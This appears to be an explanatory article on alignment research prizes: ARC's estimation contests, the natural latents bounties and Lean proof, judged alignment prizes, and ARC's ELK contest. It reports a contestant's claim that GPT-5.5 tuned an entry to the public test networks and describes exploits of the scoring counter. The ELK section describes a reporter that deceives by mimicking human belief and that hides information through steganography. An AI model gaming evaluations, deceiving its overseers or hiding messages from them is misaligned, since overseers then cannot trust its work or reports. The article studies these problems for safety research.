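In the example with four arrows, the certificate has √2 on the diagonal, −1 for the pairs with dot product 1, and +1 for the pair with dot product 0. The total is 4√2 − 6, or about −0.34. Angell's algorithm takes about 1/ε rounds of at most nm steps each. It confirms ARC's guess that the weaker target was achievable, but it doesn't satisfy ARC's original terms.

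ARC also changed what it wanted from an estimator. It had hoped for estimates that would never be negative for any v, but now expected this to be too hard, partly because of a related result by Eric Neyman. Neyman showed that unless P = PP, no fast estimator can have ARC's other desired properties and also respect every proof that f(x) is at least 0 for all x. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of a circuit's inputs make it output 1, and P = PP would imply P = NP.

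The new requirement covers one case at a time. An estimator may guess x = 0 until someone asks about v = (1, −1, 1) and supplies a proof that this particular sum can't be negative. It must then revise its guess. ARC had spent $1,500, learned that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution, and relaxed one of its goals. Neyman's theorem was a much better reason to relax the goal than the few months without a solution, which were only weak evidence that the problem was hard.

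### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of estimating a neural network's behaviour more accurately than random sampling can. Neyman and colleagues explain why this could matter for safety. Suppose developers have a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs, and want to train a model until it almost never produces them. They need to know how often the detector would go off. If it would go off once in a trillion inputs, running the model on a million inputs would almost certainly not trigger it, so the developers could not measure the rate this way.

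Using the detector's structure can reduce the number of samples needed. If the detector goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, the combined probability is 10^(−18). Estimating it directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic algorithm can use structure to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. In Winer's average-case version, this should hold for every type of network and every degree of precision, with the error averaged over random networks of that type. For a trained network, the algorithm would also need advice describing the structure that training has created.

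ARC claims only that using structure can match sampling in general, although it expects to do much better on trained networks. The counterexample from OpenAI's model is consistent with this limited claim, but Hilton and colleagues found logarithmic speedups for some problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

Winer gives a rule of thumb for "mechanistic" rather than a definition: never assume that behaviour you have not seen, in the whole network or any part of it, resembles behaviour you have seen. One example is to estimate the average of a function that equals +1 for each number below 2^30 with an even number of prime factors and −1 for each of the others. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with an even number of prime factors and 480 with an odd number, sampling gives an estimate of (520 − 480)/1,000, or 0.04, because it assumes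 the unchecked numbers follow the same pattern.

A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two kinds are equally common and that they are unrelated from one number to the next. Under these assumptions, the 1,000 checks provide no information about the other numbers, and the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The estimator may choose which numbers to check at random, but it may not extrapolate from them. Its accuracy depends on both assumptions, the first of which is a theorem. Winer wrote in June that the second was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November. If such an assumption were false in another problem, ARC would expect to find an argument that explains the failure and corrects the estimate.

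### Passing cumulants through a network

ARC's best evidence for the principle concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function such as ReLU. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a particular network with random weights and estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them.

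They use cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm, cumulant propagation, refines one that ARC described in 2022. It works layer by layer:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
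2. Multiply by the weights. This step is exact. For example, the variance of a neuron in the first layer is the sum of its squared weights, about 2.
3. Apply ReLU and approximate the new cumulants. For a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 2, the average after ReLU is 1/√π, or about 0.56.
4. Repeat for each layer, and return the means at the end.

After the first layer, the input to a neuron is no longer exactly normal. If it has mean 0.5 and variance 1, the normal approximation gives an average of 0.698 after ReLU. A third cumulant of 0.3 lowers this average by about 0.009. Such corrections are usually small in wide networks, because each neuron adds up many weakly related values. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer.

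Third-order cumulants for 256 neurons form a table of 256³ entries, or nearly 17 million. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form with about n² numbers instead of n³, where n is the width. Higher orders shrink by the same factor, which makes the method faster than sampling. For a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². The theorem covers networks with polynomial functions in place of ReLU, but their experiments used ReLU.

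The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of its algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even larger for rare events. The algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples require. It often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised the code for its hardware.

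The method gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for L hidden layers of width n, the relative squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. At width 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8, which multiplies the bound by 512 for third-order cumulants (K = 3). Nobody has yet matched sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, so this case of the principle remains open.

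The method also assumes random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the algorithm would need advice about which to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the advice as training changes the weights, to be much harder. ARC's earlier experiments on small trained language models were less encouraging. According to *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Jacob Hilton, the best methods that used only inputs and outputs beat those that used the model's internals, although both beat naive sampling.

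### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition on the same problem. An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each neuron. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the ranking. The organisers approximated the true averages by running each Phase 1 network on roughly a billion inputs.

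| Phase | Hidden layers × width | Budget per network (arithmetic operations) | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May | 8 × 256 | 6.8 × 10^10 | none |
| Phase 1, June to August | 32 × 256 | 2.72 × 10^11 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, closed 17 October | 16 × 1,024 | 2.2 × 10^12 | $100,000 |

The warm-up and Phase 1 figures come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In every phase, the budget is enough to run the network normally on about 65,000 inputs. First prize is $25,000 in Phase 1 and $50,000 in Phase 2.

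The score for each network is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by 0.5 if the entry uses less than half. If an entry exceeds the budget, its predictions for every neuron in that network are set to zero. The final score is the average over many networks, and lower is better. Running fewer inputs doesn't improve a plain sampler's score, because halving their number doubles the mean squared error. The contest rules on AIcrowd allow any method, including sampling, but Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

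### The leading methods in Phase 1

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), by the participant jamesrahenry, gives details from the public write-ups, which jamesrahenry digested with the help of AI tools.

Many leading entries chose their inputs carefully instead of at random. Doubling the input to one of these ReLU networks doubles its output, so the problem reduces to averaging over directions. Four teams built the same set of directions from 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular lines. Lines from different groups always meet at the same angle. Taking both directions along each line gives 66,048 inputs. The expected error is about a third lower than with the same number of random inputs in opposite pairs. The teams then saved computation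 by skipping neurons that rarely or never became active.

Cumulants also helped correct sampling estimates. Team Puffi predicted the values in the ninth layer, compared them with the sampled values, and used the difference to adjust the final answer, which cut the error by 17.6%. The team also submitted an entry that used no sampling. It had 77% less error at layer 32 than ARC's third-order method, and about half the error of the fourth-order method with roughly 1/200 of the computation, but it still scored worse than plain random sampling.

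| Method in Phase 1 | Public score, in units of 10^(−8) |
|---|---|
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 1.8 |
| Team Puffi, structured sampling with a cumulant correction | 9.1 |
| Plain random sampling | about 65 |
| Team Puffi, no sampling | 165 |

The leading entry's error is about a fifth of the structured samplers', so it probably does more than choose a good fixed set of inputs. Without a write-up, outsiders cannot tell whether it is mechanistic.

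The Phase 1 results went against ARC's expectation about which methods would do best. They are weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, because a good mechanistic estimator could exist even if contestants failed to find it in two months. ARC's theorem also applies to a fixed depth as the width grows, so it does not guarantee anything for networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. Still, the principle is supposed to cover such networks, and the published methods without sampling did not match even the simplest sampler.

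For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods based on cumulants. This returned the ratio of depth to width to 1/64, as in ARC's successful experiments. jamesrahenry measured the depth at which plain sampling overtakes a simple analytic method. It was below 24 layers at width 64 and at least 48 at width 1,024, which is encouraging for analytic methods on the 16-layer networks of Phase 2. However, those tests limited sampling to twice as many runs as the network has neurons per layer. The contest allows a much larger budget, which keeps improving sampling but not a cumulant method of fixed order.

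A participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. By early December 2026, the organisers did not appear to have published final results for either phase, so it is not yet public whether the winning entries are mechanistic.

### A score compared with a theorem

When entries are scored, partial progress earns credit without anyone having to judge its worth. In the matrix contest, ARC had to decide whether an analysis or a related result deserved $500. In the 2026 contest, even a 1% improvement counts, and AI systems can work towards one by trial and error. Hilton and colleagues wanted to learn how far AI systems could get this way, and encouraged contestants to use language models.

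But participants can score well without explaining their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry's first survey, mentions a participant who examined 1,405 submissions and found 864 that scored better than the participant's own, nearly all without a write-up. Publishing a method helps competitors for the same prize. ARC therefore reserved $30,000 across the two phases for the best algorithmic contributions, which it chooses at its own discretion, as it did for its 2022 judged prize. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

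The score also depends on a program that counts arithmetic operations, and ARC warned from the start that contestants could hack it. One participant found that the program counted the multiplications in certain large calculations but not the additions, which let an entry do roughly twice the permitted arithmetic. The participant reported the bug and did not select the affected entry for the final ranking. Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard had errors far lower than the published methods could explain. Both disappeared when the organisers recalculated the scores, and the organisers did not publicly explain why. In Phase 2, AIcrowd required all computation to go through the counting program and banned compiled code and parallel threads.

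Contestants could also tune their programs to the public test networks. One contestant reported that GPT-5.5 had done this and that a second AI model had detected it. The organisers planned to rank the final entries on new networks generated from a secret seed.

AI systems wrote much of the code. One contestant, who submitted an 82-page report, said they had edited none of the code by hand. Another entry, which lists Claude Opus 5 as an author, was designed around a component that used 61% of the computation. Its creators later found that removing this component barely changed the predictions. ARC allows such entries, but asks contestants to disclose how they used AI and to label explanations they have not checked. The 82-page report also suggests that teams may have converged on similar methods because they used similar AI models. If so, it is less informative that four teams arrived at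 the same set of directions.

The contest did produce theorems. The participant kaileh57 proved a limit on methods that average over a fixed set of directions with nonnegative weights, for an idealised network of infinite width. With at most 66,048 directions, no such method can reduce the theorem's measure of error by more than about 0.02% compared with the set the four teams used. Other contestants could learn from this to try something else, such as negative weights or directions chosen for each network. They could not have learned this from a score of 9.1 × 10^(−8), since the next entry might always be better.

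## The natural latents bounties

In spring 2025, alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for each of two conjectures about when different minds must share a concept. One is now a theorem, though with an enormous constant, and the other has a counterexample. For about two months that year, Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved the first conjecture.

### Concepts that two minds must share

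*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses a biased die as its main example. Suppose somebody rolls the die 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Either batch is enough to estimate the bias fairly well, and for someone who already knows the bias, the first batch is no help in predicting the second. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent, a variable that can be recovered from either of two observed variables alone and that makes them independent given its value. "Latent" means that the variable helps explain the observations but isn't observed directly. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated regions.

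Wentworth and Lorell want to know when people can translate an AI system's concepts into their own. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal variables, so agreement about predictions does not guarantee that a translation exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that a natural latent guarantees one. Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observed variables, X and Y, and each uses a latent that fully explains how X and Y depend on each other. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent Bob uses.

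In the exact case, the proof is short. Alice can compute her latent from X alone or from Y alone, and the two answers always agree. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X and Y are independent, so the two answers are too. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X as his latent, since X and Y are independent once X is known, or he could use Y. Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must be recoverable from X alone and from Y alone. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide part of the world into X and Y, and on the probabilities of both.

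### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Most interesting natural latents are only approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ|X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs to identify Λ. The mutual information I(X;Y|Λ) is the number of bits that someone who already knows Λ learns about Y from X.

They have used two definitions. Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if

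I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ;X|Y) ≤ ε and I(Λ;Y|X) ≤ ε.

It is a deterministic natural latent with error ε if

I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X) ≤ ε.

The stochastic definition requires only that X and Y carry nearly the same information about Λ, while the deterministic definition requires each to determine Λ almost completely. Adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to Λ leaves the stochastic errors unchanged but raises H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y) by one bit each. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with the same error, but the reverse is not true.

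A coin shows the difference more simply than a die. Suppose the coin's bias, meaning its chance of heads, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and let X and Y be the numbers of heads in two batches of 1,000 flips. The second batch adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias. The stochastic errors of the bias are therefore about 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, a total of 1 bit. Its deterministic error is infinite, because no finite number of flips reveals every digit of the bias.

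Rounding solves this, but it matters how coarsely we round:

| Latent Λ | I(X;Y\|Λ) | H(Λ\|X) + H(Λ\|Y) | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Whether X is above 500 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Which of 4 equal ranges X is in | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Which of 16 equal ranges X is in | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| X itself | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The latent leaves X and Y strongly dependent when there are few ranges, but with too many, Y no longer reveals which range X is in. Sixteen ranges give a total of 1.3 bits, not much more than the 1 bit given by the exact bias.

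### The first bounty

The April 2025 bounty was for a proof of the conjecture that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error of roughly ε. Wentworth and Lorell would accept 2ε or 3ε, and reserved judgement on much larger factors. The bound had to hold for every ε, not just for very small ones. They might also pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems.

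When all the errors are zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. The possible values of X and Y then fall into non-overlapping blocks, and X and Y are independent within each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic natural latent consists of this label plus noise. In the coin example, nearby biases produce overlapping numbers of heads, so there are no separate blocks and no obvious boundaries to draw.

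Wentworth and Lorell wanted the result because it would simplify their theory. In an earlier version of their paper, from March 2025, they asked when one agent can "faithfully" express its latents in terms of another's. To answer this with stochastic latents, they needed random functions and had to assume that the two agents' latents influence each other only through the environment. With deterministic latents, ordinary functions are enough and the assumption is unnecessary. But if the conjecture were false, requiring latents to be deterministic might exclude many realistic cases.

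### A proof with a false step

On 22 August 2025, after working on the problem for most of four months, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof and closed the bounty. Their post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", argues as follows:

1. Replace Λ with a new latent drawn at random from the distribution that X alone implies for Λ. Once X is known, Y reveals nothing more about the new latent, so one of the three errors is now exactly zero.
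2. Show that the other errors have grown by at most a constant factor.
3. Adjust the latent until no error can fall without another rising.
4. At that point, if the same observation is compatible with two values of the latent, both values imply the same distribution for X. Merging them therefore does no harm, and after all such mergers the observations determine the latent.

A reader illustrated the idea with a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, both depending on the temperature. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature. The theorem would replace the exact temperature with something coarser, roughly whether the mirror fogs at that temperature. Another reader noted that this works only if the mirror and the skin respond at about the same temperature.

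Step 2 relied on a separate result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was supposed to hold for every distribution. The step works for the coin, where drawing a new bias from the first batch changes the errors from 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits to about 0.29, 0.79 and 0. The total rises only from 1 bit to 1.08.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood were planning to try for the bounty when the proof appeared. They decided to study the proof instead, hoping to improve its overall factor of 9. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in it, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026).

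The proof of the resampling result shrank most of the probabilities towards zero and then used an approximation that is accurate only when the two probabilities being compared have a ratio close to 1. Shrinking both probabilities does not change their ratio, so it does not make the approximation more accurate. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 differ by a factor of two, and so do 0.0002 and 0.0001. Gillen and Harwood found a distribution for which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10. With Lorell's help, they then found others that showed there was no limit to how large this factor could be.

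Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical counterexamples but dismissed them as rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood also blamed rounding errors at first. They spent a day looking for a bug in their own code before checking the numbers with higher-precision software, which they found had a bug too.

Wentworth and Lorell had already announced that they would largely abandon stochastic latents, and in September 2025 they published a version of their paper based on the deterministic definition. The paper's theorems still hold because their proofs don't use the resampling result. But Wentworth and Lorell could no longer claim that the deterministic definition was as general as the stochastic one.

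### Attempts at a repair

The counterexamples refuted only the resampling result, so the conjecture itself might still have been true. Lorell tried measuring error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can become very large when one distribution gives a tiny probability to something likely under the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence prevents this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. On 31 October, Lorell published a proof that with this measure, resampling leaves every error at most five times the sum of the original errors. But the rest of the theory used the old measure, and Lorell did not yet have a good reason to prefer the new one.

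Gillen and Harwood searched numerically for distributions that violated the conjecture. They compared the smallest possible total of the three deterministic errors with that of the three stochastic errors. The largest ratio they found was about 1.82, when X and Y were each a fair coin flip. Variables with three values gave similar results. They concluded that the conjecture was probably true, although the search was much less reliable for larger variables.

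They also tried to prove it using only the simplest deterministic latents: a constant, a copy of X or a copy of Y. These have errors I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) respectively, so the best of them has an error equal to the smallest of the three. The conjecture would follow if stochastic latents could never do much better than that.

A reader ruled this out with an example. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are the same and whose other bits are independent. The shared bits form an exact natural latent, but the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits. Any proof would therefore have to construct more complicated latents. Gillen and Harwood had no good leads, but thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

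### Lorell's Lean proof

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, after spending about a month experimenting with ways to get AI models to state and prove the theorem. For any X and Y with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of X and Y such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ 1771 × [ I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) ].

This factor is much larger than the bounty's target. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the theorem guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 5,313ε. For the coin, it guarantees a total error of at most about 1,771 bits, but a constant has a total error of 3.9 bits.

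Readers began to lower the constant almost immediately, mostly with AI models. One used Claude Fable to reach 698, and later work reached 96. Even at 96, the bound isn't useful for the coin, because applied to the bias, it beats a constant only when each batch has more than about 3 × 10^58 flips. The theorem is more informative when X and Y share a lot of information and the stochastic errors are tiny.

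The constant must be at least about 1.948, because another reader found an example with that ratio. Lorell had suspected that the true value was 1.838, which kept coming up in numerical tests. If the best constant is close to 2, the result will be nearly as strong as Wentworth and Lorell originally hoped.

### Two coins and a stricter conjecture

Lorell's theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so a deterministic latent could reduce one error while increasing another. One reader wanted a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent Γ leaves X and Y no more dependent than the stochastic latent does, and H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) is at most a constant times the stochastic latent's corresponding errors. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that uses only two coins.

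Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y equal X except that it is wrong with probability q = 0.1. Learning Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X, so the two share 0.531 bits. The stochastic latent V reveals X with probability λ = 0.1 and is otherwise blank. Its errors are

- I(X;Y|V) = 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478,
- I(V;X|Y) = 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047,
- I(V;Y|X) = 0.

A deterministic latent must now bring I(X;Y|Γ) down to 0.478 or less. A constant leaves it at 0.531, so it just fails. Any other Γ has to distinguish some of the four possible outcomes. Arrange these in a circle, so that neighbours share the value of X or of Y:

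(0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0).

Each pair of neighbours that Γ distinguishes adds half of 0.469 bits to H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y). Dividing a circle into parts takes at least two cuts, so the sum is at least 0.469 bits for any Γ that is not constant. A copy of X gives exactly 0.469 bits, 10 times as much as V. In general, the ratio is 1/λ, so it is 100 when λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

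The example is consistent with Lorell's theorem, since V has a total error of 0.525 bits and a copy of X has only 0.469. A constant has 0.531. The stricter version fails because a stochastic latent can reveal X one time in ten, which reduces the dependence slightly and adds little redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal X only some of the time here. If we let Γ exceed the limit by just 0.054 bits, a constant qualifies and has no redundancy error. The reader who had proposed the stricter version agreed that it was false and began working on a weaker one.

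### The maximal redund bounty

Wentworth and Lorell announced their other bounty in May 2025. They call Γ a redund with error ε if I(Γ;X|Y) and I(Γ;Y|X) are both at most ε. A redund needn't explain how X and Y depend on each other. In the coin example, whether the first batch has more than 500 heads is a redund with error less than 0.06 bits.

A maximal redund Ω is a redund that contains everything the other redunds reveal about X and Y. The conjecture was that any two variables have one, that X and Y almost determine it, and that all its errors are at most a small constant times ε. This conjecture would also have implied the first, so a solution was originally worth $1,000.

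The exact case is again easy. Suppose we draw a point for each value of X and each value of Y, and join two points if the values can occur together. The maximal redund is the connected group of points that contains the observed values. Information theorists call this quantity the Gács–Körner common information. A reader who had run into a similar problem warned that researchers had long struggled to extend it to approximate cases.

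Grisha Pochuev later posted a counterexample. Let X be a string of n random bits, and let Y be a copy of X that is entirely erased with probability ε.

1. Each bit of X is a redund with error ε, because Y reveals it except when the string is erased.
2. A maximal redund Ω must therefore make it possible to recover each bit almost perfectly.
3. Ω must also reveal very little about whether an erasure has happened, because I(Ω;Y|X) has to be small. If ε is small enough, Ω must therefore still contain most of the bits when Y has lost them.
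4. In that case Ω reveals about n bits that Y doesn't. Since this happens with probability ε, I(Ω;X|Y) is roughly nε, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε once n is large enough.

This refutes the conjecture for every constant, but a slightly weaker theorem could still be true. In Pochuev's example, Y is itself nearly a maximal redund. Its largest error is the entropy of an event with probability ε, regardless of the string's length. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.081 bits, or about 8ε. The ratio of the error to ε grows only like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks.

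An idea another reader had sketched in May 2025 also rules out this weaker theorem. Let X be N fair coin flips, and let Y be a copy in which each flip is wrong with a small probability q. Each flip in X is a redund, with an error that depends only on q. Every combination of a flip and its copy is possible, so nothing that varies with a flip can be recovered without error both from the flip alone and from its copy alone. Each flip that Ω captures therefore adds some minimum error. The reader had not proved that these errors add up, but they do, by the chain rule for mutual information, because the pairs are independent. For a fixed q, Ω's error therefore grows without limit as N increases, while each redund's error stays the same.

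Neither Wentworth nor Lorell appears to have replied publicly to Pochuev or said whether the counterexample earns any of the $500, which the terms left to their judgement. The reader who gave the coin-flip example suggested limiting the conjecture to variables with a suitable hierarchical structure, because the physical world might mostly produce variables of that kind. Nobody has yet stated exactly what that structure would be.

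### Checking the statement

Lean could have caught the false step in the August 2025 proof, but not a mistake in the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For some recent theorems, a reader would have to check thousands of lines of definitions to know what has been proved. Lorell's statement is easier to check because it needs only entropy, mutual information and finite tables of probabilities.

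The proof also had an unusually good independent check. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had written the same conjecture in Lean without using AI. With a little code to connect the two versions, the researcher found that Lorell's proof also proved the independent version. A stricter checking tool, designed to resist deliberate cheating, accepted the result. The researcher could therefore believe the theorem without trusting anything an AI model had written. Lean itself could still be flawed, and Xena notes that it has had a bug that undermined its guarantee.

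The follow-up work shows why such checks are necessary. One reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observed variables, then noticed that the proof used the wrong definition. It assumed that one could recover the latent from all but one of the variables together, whereas the reader had meant from any single variable. The reader later proved both versions. Claude Opus 5 checked the proof of the 698 bound and confirmed the result, but found that the main theorem in the files still had the constant 1771.

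### What an unread proof is worth

Lorell considered the proof too ugly to present and did not publish an explanation of it in ordinary language. When a reader asked whether the difficulty came from a missing theory or from an unnatural conjecture, Lorell didn't know. Wentworth and Lorell now have good reason to believe that deterministic latents are as general as stochastic ones, up to a constant factor. They don't yet have a practical way to construct the deterministic latent, which they would need to find one in real data.

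The failed proof described what the best latents look like and how to merge their values, and Wentworth and Lorell had expected these insights to help with their later work. It was also written for people to read, which is how Gillen and Harwood found the mistake. The Lean proof is correct, but so far it has provided little of what Thurston meant by understanding. Lorell's next goals were a smaller constant, a simpler proof and an explicit construction. One reader promised to study the proof for as long as necessary once someone reached a small constant, and others expected to learn much more about the problem from a nearly optimal bound than from a loose one.

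The theorem's importance is also unclear. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell described it as the main bottleneck in their work and expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their next work on natural latents. A year later, one of the people improving the bounds, who had used a great deal of AI computation to do so, said the theorem was not especially important to the wider research programme.

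## Alignment prizes decided by judges

Most questions in alignment are not ready for a bounty because nobody can yet state exactly what would count as an answer. Between 2017 and 2023, four contests offered money for progress on such questions and had judges decide which entries made any. In one, run by ARC, the judges tried to refute each entry. In another, the winning entries included theorems about when an AI system will resist shutdown.

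### The AI Alignment Prize and its successor

Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) asked for "technical, philosophical and strategic ideas for AI alignment", which covers nearly everything in the field. The first round drew so many entries that the three organizers tripled the planned $5,000 (*Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*).

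| Round | Entries | Paid | One winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | over 40 | $15,000 | Garrabrant on how optimising a stand-in measure goes wrong |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | Everitt and Hutter on reinforcement learning |
| April–June 2018 | from 12 people | $10,000 | Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | Demski and Garrabrant on embedded agency |

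The organisers then stopped awarding the prize because participation kept falling. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one of them said the main resource it took was time rather than money. Some readers had given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. Others thought the money went to researchers who would have done the same work anyway. A reader of *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* had already objected to rewarding a 67-page paper that was under way before the contest. Someone replied that people who do good alignment work should be well paid for it regardless.

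The prize did prompt at least one influential essay, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a proposal to base alignment on a mathematical theory of agents that learn. Kosoy, who is usually reluctant to publish without a substantial theorem, said the agenda would probably have appeared much later, or not at all, without the prize.

Five years later ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda's mathematics submitted before October 2023. ALTER's list of eligible topics included infra-Bayesian logic, part of a theory for agents too uncertain to settle on a single set of probabilities. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and four judges would each score each finalist from 0 to 4. If nobody reached 12 points out of 16, ALTER would keep the money. It planned to announce the winner but not the scores. No winner or number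 of entries appears to be public.

Judging was flexible in a smaller contest to explain infra-Bayesian ideas in the language of game theory. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra Bayes* reports that no entry did exactly what the sponsor had asked, but one explanation was good enough to earn 75% of the $1,480 pool.

### ARC's contest of proposals and counterexamples

ARC's contest in early 2022 was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI model to report what it knows. Holden Karnofsky's *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* illustrates the problem using a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and one model, the predictor, has learned to predict what they will show. If a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of a camera, the predictor may represent the theft internally while correctly predicting a normal-looking video.

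Developers want to train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, which is when the developers most need a true answer.

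Entrants had to propose a way to train the reporter to be a direct translator. The judges then looked for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the training would produce a bad reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine difficult features that such a situation might have. For example, simulating a person might be much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, or the thief might hide the tampering so well that no later check could reveal it.

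Even without solving the problem, a proposal won at least $5,000 if the judges needed a new assumption to defeat it, and could win up to $50,000 if it was especially promising. After ARC published a new counterexample, later proposals had to survive it too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, though several contained ideas or counterexamples new to it. None of the winning strategies appears to have become a theorem or a standard method. After the contest, Mark Xu of ARC thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of a complete solution, and that a simple trick had mostly been ruled out.

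### A reporter that helps another AI

One popular proposal was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers would give the second AI more information because they would differ depending on whether the diamond was safe or a screen had hidden its theft, while a human simulator would answer "the diamond is there" in both cases.

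The judges' first counterexample was steganography, hiding a message in innocent-looking text. If the reporter can phrase each answer in 16 ways, its choice of phrasing carries four bits, so 1,000 answers can carry 4,000 bits about the predictor's state. The second AI can use these bits to do its task very well even if the answers are false. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, so proposals that failed on this counterexample received only an honourable mention.

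Many entrants had anticipated this. They restricted the reporter to a few possible answers, such as yes and no, and checked that its answers to different questions were consistent, so it could no longer produce each answer independently.

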